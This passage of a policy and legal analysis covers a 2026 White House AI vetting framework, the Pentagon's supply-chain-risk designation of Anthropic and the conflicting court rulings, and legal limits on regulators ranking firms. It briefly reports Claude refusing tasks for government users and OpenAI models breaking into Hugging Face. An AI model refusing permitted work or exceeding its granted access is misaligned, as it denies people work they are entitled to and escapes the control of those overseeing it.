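The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that these models are generally cheaper to use and that in August they were still less capable than the best closed American models. Many come from Chinese developers, which have little reason to volunteer for an American review. One source told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

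The exemption for open models makes sense only while they remain well behind closed ones. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. An open model with dangerous abilities would therefore need review before release even more than a closed one. Officials seem to have recognized this, since they told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

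The White House has given little reason for keeping the framework private. The June order classifies the test of hacking abilities, which is understandable because the details could help attackers, but it doesn't classify the framework. An official told Axios only that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling".

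Twenty-eight organizations sent Trump a letter on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture.

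The complaint about large companies is partly right. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. The three leading developers helped shape rules that a future rival may have to follow without having seen them. A small company close to the frontier can't tell whether it will need to allow a month for review, and it may not volunteer for a process it knows nothing about. But the review falls mainly on the largest developers, while companies with weaker or open models can release them without waiting. The framework would favor large companies most if customers or agencies came to treat a completed review as a mark of quality, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

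Protect Democracy went to court on September 1 to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The White House had still not published the text by September 10, according to CBS News. In early December, there was still no federal statute that specified when the government could hold back a model or how developers could appeal.

### What officials sorted developers by

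The administration often spoke of trust, but mostly about the customers who received models early. In that respect its approach resembled the validated end-user program, except that the Commerce Department publishes that program's criteria and members. The administration disclosed neither for its trusted partners. How it sorted the developers themselves is less clear, and the best evidence is its treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July:

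| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Status when the government stepped in | Already launched | Not yet launched |
| What the government used | A legal order | A request |
| First access for approved customers | June 26, Mythos 5 only | June 26 |
| End of the restrictions | June 30 | Go-ahead for broad launch on July 8 |

The models' capabilities explain much of how the government treated the two companies. The June order bases coverage on hacking ability, and both companies had just built models that were much better than their predecessors. Both ended up with a limited release on the same day, even though officials were on much worse terms with one of them. Capability explains less well why the government suspended Fable over something that, if Anthropic was right, an unrestricted OpenAI model could also do.

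The government showed little sign of considering developers' safety records. Neither the order nor press accounts of the framework mention a company's past incidents, internal practices or record of keeping promises. Anthropic had spent weeks testing with the government, but it got no warning or chance to fix the problem before the letter took effect. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and days later the White House still invited it to review the framework, along with Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own. However, officials may have discussed these incidents in private, and the unpublished framework may take a company's record into account in ways that nobody has reported.

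Relations with officials probably mattered too, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Officials gave Anthropic an order with a 90-minute deadline but only made a request to OpenAI. This difference may be innocent, because OpenAI only had to delay launching Sol, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. The restrictions on Anthropic also ended sooner, which would be surprising if officials mainly wanted to punish it.

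Probably, capability determined which developers the government worried about, and cooperation and timing affected how harshly it treated them. A developer could predict that a model with strong hacking abilities would attract attention, but it could not plan for a faster release because it could not know which safety measures, if any, would help.

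## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon predates the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter and, unlike the letter, has led to court rulings. In March 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. This designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers federal systems, and it lets agencies exclude the supplier. A federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

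### The dispute over two contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic as good until the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than it gave commercial customers. It let them use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for instance, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

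In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred.

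The department did not want a supplier to have a say in how it fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. This is a reasonable concern for a military buyer, because a commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work.

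On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the department's term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

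Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The department then told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, that it insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and that it had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified that operation as the January one to capture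 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

### What the two statutes require

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers military procurement, and on section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018 for federal agencies generally. The statutes look alike, but they define the risk differently and give the supplier different rights. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court's opinion, sets out the requirements of section 4713, and the district court's order covers section 3252:

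| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What officials must find in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
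| Notice to the supplier | No advance notice required | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and notify Congress. The department's rules require a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The section gives the supplier fewer rights than contractors usually have when the government bars them from federal work. The district court suggested that Congress had in mind foreign enemies, who mostly have no constitutional right to a hearing.

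Both statutes concern what a supplier might do to a system, and neither mentions trustworthiness, so the department had to express its distrust of Anthropic as a prediction about Claude.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech.

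To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Amodei had written and spoken publicly about AI in weapons and surveillance, and the government did not dispute that its measures would deter such speech, so the main dispute was over the government's motive.

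Lin relied partly on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's behavior in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin also noted that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for about two years, but she found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public.

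The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. This did not persuade Lin, partly because the department did not act as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after publicly punishing it.

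The government's technical case had also weakened by August. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The district court concluded that "trust" was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic, and that the government distrusted the company largely because of the company's criticism.

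Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252 and that the designation was arbitrary. The department admitted procedural errors, and its record did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered. She found that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process entitled Anthropic to a chance to respond before the government acted, since the government had not shown that the matter was urgent. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

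### The ruling in Washington

Section 4713 sends challenges straight to the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

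The majority read section 4713 broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates it so as to deny a function, whatever the developer's motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the definition ["turns on what Anthropic does"](#).

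Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

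Some of this evidence is thin. Lin's judgment describes one case of such refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The two limits in dispute were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in the military's version. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a government lawyer told the court the department feared Anthropic would try to enforce them anyway by changing Claude's behavior. A company that won't accept a contract term might build its objection into the next model, but the department had no evidence that Anthropic had done so.

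The judges' worries about unpredictability also apply to rival models. At the hearing in May, Katsas said Claude might not work as the government wanted and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from them in openly refusing the department's contract term.

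The majority held that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of taking less intrusive measures. Otherwise he would have had to examine every possible use of Claude by each main contractor, which the judges thought would be slow, costly and uncertain.

The department had also skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires, claiming urgency. Anthropic received a short notice on March 4 but told the court that it did not receive the determination itself until March 19 (Anthropic, 2026). It then responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. It also held that the department had not violated due process, because the need for speed allowed a hearing after the exclusion.

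The harmless-error argument seems weak. Hegseth reviewed Anthropic's objections himself, after announcing on February 27 that his decision was final. His refusal to change his mind in June is little evidence that Anthropic couldn't have persuaded him before he committed himself in public. A regulator that wants to correct mistaken distrust should hear from a company before it decides, or have someone else review the decision.

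The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but it found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not because of its advocacy.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA, her dissent dealt only with that issue, so she did not address the speech and due process claims.

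She concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers hostile acts, because Congress listed it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe acts of that kind. The law's history supported this reading, since Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". She would therefore have limited the statute to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the department what it would not allow and had put those limits in a contract.

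Henderson also objected to how the majority's reading would affect other suppliers. If "manipulate" just means control and "deny" just means decline, a supplier meets the definition whenever it is able and willing to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable. Manipulation by such a supplier would be certain, not merely a risk. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

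The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713, though it had written "adversary" in the earlier statute, which suggests that it wanted to cover more than foreign enemies. It also attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But a friendly American company can employ a saboteur, so "any person" still makes sense if the statute requires deception. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Henderson's reading also better explains why Congress called the problem a supply chain risk, since a buyer can see an open restriction in the contract and buy something else.

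### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference between the rulings. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, a much narrower category than "any person" who might "manipulate" one, the wording in the statute before the D.C. Circuit. That court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, so both courts can be right about whether Anthropic fits the definition each applied.

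The courts also reviewed different decisions. Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation and the two most openly punitive measures, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's announcement about contractors. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713, and its record also included Anthropic's later objections and Hegseth's reply. But both courts considered Michael's memo and the same negotiations.

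Even allowing for this, the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that the designation itself was retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found that another designation, signed the same day by the same official, was not. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court's finding, because he threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted a contract term and did not ask it to stop talking to the press. Michael's memo supports Lin's finding, because he cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

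The term Anthropic refused probably explains why the department wanted to stop using Claude. It is a much weaker explanation for why Trump banned Claude from non-military agencies, or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin required the government to prove it would have taken the same steps without Anthropic's speech, so mixed evidence favored Anthropic in her court. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the department on national security.

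The due process rulings differ for a similar reason. Lin saw no emergency, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that there was one. The department was still negotiating with Anthropic on March 4 and gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests it could have taken a few days to hear the company first.

### The government as buyer and as regulator

Both sides agreed that the department could stop buying Claude. A buyer may choose a supplier whose terms it prefers without proving that the one it rejects is dangerous. A regulator decides how a company may deal with everyone else, so the law usually requires it to have better reasons and follow a fairer process.

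In free speech cases, courts give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it acts as a sovereign, and they balance its interest in working efficiently against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply because the government had used its power as a sovereign, although she thought Anthropic would have won under it too. The D.C. Circuit treated the exclusion as the result of a failed contract negotiation.

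The measures against Anthropic went well beyond an ordinary refusal to buy its products. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin wrote that Trump's order, for example, would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and that Hegseth's announcement would have barred a company from defense work if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. A government lawyer conceded in March that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and said he didn't know why Hegseth had announced it.

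The section 4713 designation falls between a purchasing decision and a regulation. It stops the department from buying Claude and contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on work for the department, though contractors can still use Claude on other work. It doesn't prevent Anthropic from releasing a model to the public, and it would not give an AI regulator the power to license developers or delay their products.

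A large buyer can hurt a company almost as much as a regulator can. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the government's announcements. Anthropic estimated in a lawsuit that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That figure is the company's own, but the inquiries suggest that private customers took the government's distrust seriously.

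For the military, trusting a supplier mostly meant being confident that it would not obstruct military operations. Anthropic refused to sell Claude for uses that it thought Claude could not perform safely, which a safety regulator might count in the company's favor. If the government used one list of trusted companies for both military purchasing and safety regulation, a developer could lose its place by being cautious. The ruling in Washington could also make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Safety regulators would then hear less from the people who know a model's weaknesses best.

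### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary ["virtually unchecked power"](#) over contractors, that he had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. If the court refuses, or Anthropic loses again, the company can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

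The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did in September. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts will have reached opposite conclusions about much the same events, and the Supreme Court will be more likely to take the case.

The section 4713 designation remains in force until the secretary ends it in writing or a court overturns it. Lin's judgment does not require the department to buy Claude, so winning in California has not restored Anthropic's military business.

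## What the law allows when a regulator treats firms differently

The rulings on Anthropic depended heavily on the wording of two procurement statutes. A law that ranked AI developers by trustworthiness would also have to satisfy broader rules, which courts have developed in disputes over things such as water pipes, ultrasound products and wind farms. These rules allow a regulator to treat companies differently, but they limit which reasons it may use, and some require it to hear from the company.

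### Whether the agency has the power

An American agency has only the powers that legislators have given it. For forty years, federal courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, a practice called Chevron deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. A statute can still leave choices to an agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. When it does, the court checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly.

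Whether a trusted-firm scheme is legal therefore depends on how Congress words the law. If the law required an agency to set review periods according to the results of safety audits, the agency could choose the periods. If the law only required the agency to review advanced models before release, the agency would have to argue that its power to review models includes a power to rank their makers. A judge might well disagree, and the FDA reached a similar conclusion about its own powers when it ended precertification.

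The change also affects schemes already based on a statute. When the Federal Reserve redefined which large banking groups count as "well managed", critics said it had misread the law. Before 2024 the Fed would have needed only a reasonable reading to win in court, and now it would need the best one. But a court may never consider the question, because the banks that benefit have no reason to sue. For the same reason, lenient treatment is generally harder to challenge than harsh treatment.

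### Treating like cases alike

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency acts arbitrarily if it treats similar cases differently without a good reason.

In the 1990s, the FDA applied different rules to four nearly identical products, all injectable bubbles that make ultrasound images of the heart clearer. It reviewed three of them as drugs and the fourth, from Molecular Biosystems, as a device. The makers of the other three had to produce much more safety data, at a cost of millions of dollars, and they sued when the FDA was about to approve their rival. Judge Friedman (1997), in *Bracco Diagnostics, Inc. v. Shalala*, stopped the FDA from reviewing any of the four until it had answered the companies' petitions for a single standard. He thought the products probably met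 the legal definitions of both a drug and a device, so the FDA could choose how to treat them. But it had to treat them all the same way or explain why not, and it had given no legitimate reason. The ruling was preliminary, so Friedman decided only that the companies were likely to win.

The companies got equal treatment in July 1997, when the FDA decided to regulate these products as drugs, the stricter option, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA resolves ultrasound imbroglio, will regulate contrast agents as drugs* (1997). Likewise, if an AI developer complained about a rival's faster review, the regulator might slow the rival's review instead of speeding up the developer's. The FDA later cited *Bracco* as support for a general power to regulate devices as drugs, but a court rejected that argument, according to FDA Law Blog's *Court Decides FDA Can’t Regulate Device as Drug* (2019).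 An agency therefore can't use its duty to treat firms consistently to give itself new powers.

For AI, the agency would need a reason to review one developer's model more quickly than another's. A good audit is a valid reason if the auditors examined things the agency would otherwise have to check itself. An official's sense that a company is reliable is a poor reason unless the official can point to evidence. The rule is less useful against the kind of informal favoritism Carpenter described at the FDA, where reviewers may be quicker with companies they know. A newcomer would struggle to prove from approval times alone that the agency had treated two similar applications differently.

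### One company as a class

The Fourteenth Amendment also requires states to provide equal protection of the laws, and courts apply much the same rule to the federal government through the Fifth. Most equal protection cases concern groups, such as races or sexes, but a single person or company can sue too.

In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a homeowner had a valid claim if a village had deliberately treated her differently from similar owners without any rational basis, whatever its motive. Grace Olech and her husband had asked the Illinois village to connect their home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot easement, a right to use a strip of their land, though it required only 15 feet from other owners. It backed down after three months. Olech said the village was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit she had won. The Court let her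 case go ahead and added that the number of people treated differently doesn't matter, which is useful in an industry with so few frontier developers.

A regulator can usually satisfy the rational basis test, because almost any sensible reason counts. A developer that failed a safety audit would have little chance of winning a legal challenge, but one that faced a longer review than rivals with the same audit results would have a much better case.

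The Supreme Court restricted such claims eight years later. Anup Engquist, who worked for Oregon's agriculture department, said it had got rid of her for arbitrary and malicious reasons, and a jury agreed. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court rejected that claim, holding that public employees cannot sue merely because their employer singled them out. Chief Justice Roberts explained that some government decisions depend by nature on subjective judgments about individuals. He gave the example of a police officer who can't stop every driver on a road where nearly everyone speeds. A driver who gets the only ticket can't challenge it on the ground that the others got none, unless the officer chose by race or sex.

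The ruling covers only public employment, which Roberts contrasted with decisions made at arm's length, such as zoning and licensing. Nahmod Law's *Class-of-One Equal Protection Claims* (2013) therefore concludes that these claims are still available outside public employment. But Roberts thought Olech's claim had succeeded because the village departed from a clear standard, the 15-foot easement. An AI regulator that judged each developer's "overall trustworthiness" could argue that it had no such standard and that unequal results were unavoidable.

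New York's law could raise this problem, because its AI office can agree to relax the three-month reporting schedule for individual developers. If the office did so for one developer but refused another with the same record, the second could cite *Olech* and the office could cite *Engquist*. The office would have a fair argument, because the act sets no test for such agreements, at least in the provisions described earlier. Vague criteria can protect a regulator from this kind of lawsuit, but they make it harder for a federal agency to explain its decisions as the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

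### Laws that name a company

The Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Courts have generally assumed that the ban protects companies as well as people.

In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. The law plainly singled out Kaspersky, so when the company sued, the only question was whether the law was a punishment. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, described three tests. Courts compare the law with historical punishments and look for signs that Congress wanted to punish. They also apply a third test, usually the most important, which asks whether the burden is so out of proportion to a legitimate aim that the aim must be a pretense.

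Kaspersky lost on all of this fairly easily. Experts had told Congress that Russia could use the company's software to enter federal computers, with or without the company's help. Kaspersky objected that other companies also did business in Russia, but Tatel thought Congress could start with the threat that seemed most urgent. He also stressed that everyone outside the government could still buy the products. At the end of the opinion, as quoted by Courthouse News Service, he compared the ban to a customer taking its business elsewhere, but left open whether branding a company disloyal could ever be a punishment.

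A law that made one named AI developer wait longer for every release would be legally riskier than the Kaspersky ban, because it would delay the developer's sales to everybody. It might survive if Congress had good evidence that this developer was unusually dangerous. Tatel listed features that make a law less burdensome, including an expiry date, procedural safeguards and a chance for the company to correct the problem. But Congress has little reason to take the risk, because a rule that slowed reviews for any developer that failed an audit would cover the same company without naming it.

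### How much evidence a blacklist needs

When an agency singles out a company instead, the company can challenge the evidence. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The Pentagon gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued. It then produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts: Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI, and its founder had won an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

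In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the department's listing of Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The department had relied on Xiaomi's work on 5G and AI and on an award given to its founder. The judge suspended the listing for three reasons. First, the department's memo misquoted the statute and never explained how those two facts met its criteria. Second, Xiaomi was not "affiliated" with the Chinese military, which the judge read to require common ownership or effective control. Third, the evidence was too thin, even with the extra deference courts give agencies on national security. Xiaomi's competitors were also building phones with 5G and AI, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chili sauce brand. The government later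 agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according to JD Supra.

Xiaomi won within two months of the listing, but by mid-February its market value had already fallen by about $10 billion, and later that month a European customer canceled a planned partnership. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the list that replaced the one Xiaomi was on to a scarlet letter, and said Congress had created it partly to warn others away from the listed companies. An AI regulator that publicly named the developers it distrusted could do similar damage, whatever the formal consequences.

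A company can win on an issue in court and still stay on a government list. DroneLife (2026) reports that in August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found "no publicly stated rationale" for one of the Pentagon's grounds for listing the Chinese drone maker DJI. The court sent that issue back to the lower court to look for support in the classified record, and DJI stayed on the Pentagon's list.

For AI developers, the most useful part of the Xiaomi ruling is its requirement that evidence fit the legal test. A regulator might call a developer untrustworthy because its models could write code for attacking computers. If its rivals' models could do the same, that ability would be weak evidence of untrustworthiness. Evidence that the developer had skipped tests it had promised to run would be much stronger.

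### What the regulator must disclose

A company can't challenge evidence it hasn't seen. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near a naval site. A government committee that reviews foreign investments decided that the purchase threatened national security, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met the committee and submitted evidence, but nobody had told it what the concern was.

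Judge Henderson (2014), who later dissented in Anthropic's case, held in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that the order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process of law. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the court required the government to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and give it an opportunity to respond. The government could keep classified evidence secret. Ropes & Gray (2014) explain that Ralls's earlier chance to speak was inadequate because Ralls could not address concerns it didn't know about.

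The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but Henderson held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Congress would have to be much clearer to keep constitutional claims out of court.

Ralls owned the wind farm companies outright, which gave it a strong claim. A developer that only hoped for a faster review would have a weaker one, because due process protects property and liberty, and courts don't usually count a hope as property. They may count the faster review as property if the law entitles every developer that meets fixed criteria to it. Developers therefore have more protection if, under the law, the agency "shall" finish in 10 days than if it "may".

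### Private auditors

A government that lacks experts may want private organizations to decide which developers deserve trust. The Supreme Court set the main limit on this in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* in 1936. Congress had let a majority of coal producers and miners fix wages and hours for the whole industry, including producers who disagreed. The justices struck this down, objecting especially that it let private parties regulate their own competitors.

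The Supreme Court has been more lenient about private parties helping to regulate when officials kept control. In 1940 it upheld a new coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a government commission decided whether to approve them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a fund for telephone and internet service that a private company helps to run, because the company works under the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions. In a 2004 case about telephone regulation, the D.C. Circuit held that agencies also need permission from Congress to hand their decisions to outsiders.

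A private auditor could therefore test a developer's models, inspect its security and recommend a rating. The agency should be free to reject the recommendation and should examine some of the auditor's work itself, because an official who approves recommendations without checking them isn't really in control. The arrangement would be most dangerous if a rival developer owned the auditor or provided most of its income.

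### Why export decisions are harder to challenge

Most of these protections are much weaker in export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts government actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on public comment and court review. A company can't challenge a Commerce Department decision just by arguing that it was arbitrary, inconsistent or poorly supported. *Loper Bright* also helps less, because the justices based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act.

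A company can still argue only that the department violated the Constitution or that it clearly exceeded its powers. The second claim is hard to win. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend its place on the Entity List, where the department had put it over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. The court refused, saying that a company making this claim must show that the department violated a specific and unambiguous command in the statute.

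Under these rules, if the Commerce Department had put Xiaomi on the Entity List with the same two-page memo, the company could not have won by showing that the evidence was thin or the explanation missing. It could have argued that it didn't meet the legal criteria, but only if the error was obvious. It might also have made a constitutional claim about notice, as Ralls did.

The same is true of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The argument that using a model online isn't an export would be strong in an ordinary case, where a judge would choose the better reading of the rules, but under the export act Anthropic would probably have had to show that the department's reading was plainly impossible. Just Security adds that the government doesn't publish these letters, so a company can't easily find out whether the department has treated its rivals the same way.

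The reasons for this are that foreign policy changes quickly and that judges know less than officials about what a foreign army might do with a product. These reasons are less persuasive when the department uses export law to decide which American developers may sell to American customers. Export law would still be the most convenient way for a government to rank developers without having to defend its rankings in court.

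### Equal treatment in the EU and the UK

Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law that binds both legislators and officials. They must treat comparable situations alike unless they can objectively justify a difference. Their measures must also be proportionate, which means they must suit their aim and burden companies no more than necessary.

The steel company Arcelor relied on this principle when it challenged the EU's carbon-trading scheme, which covered steel plants but not chemical or aluminum plants. In *Arcelor* (2008), the EU's Court of Justice agreed that these industries were comparable because they all emit greenhouse gases, so the EU had to justify the difference, but the court accepted its reasons. Adding the chemical industry's roughly 34,000 plants to the roughly 10,000 already covered would have made a new scheme much harder to run, and producers of aluminum and similar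 metals emitted far less than steel makers. The court let the EU start with some industries and add others later, provided that it chose them by objective criteria.

An EU scheme for trusted AI developers would probably survive a legal challenge if it relied on audit results or past violations. The Commission would have more trouble defending benefits for companies that had merely signed its code of practice. A developer that refused to sign but supplied the same evidence about its models could argue that its situation was comparable and challenge its stricter supervision. American equal protection law usually requires only a conceivable reason for such a difference, but the Commission would have to give a stronger one.

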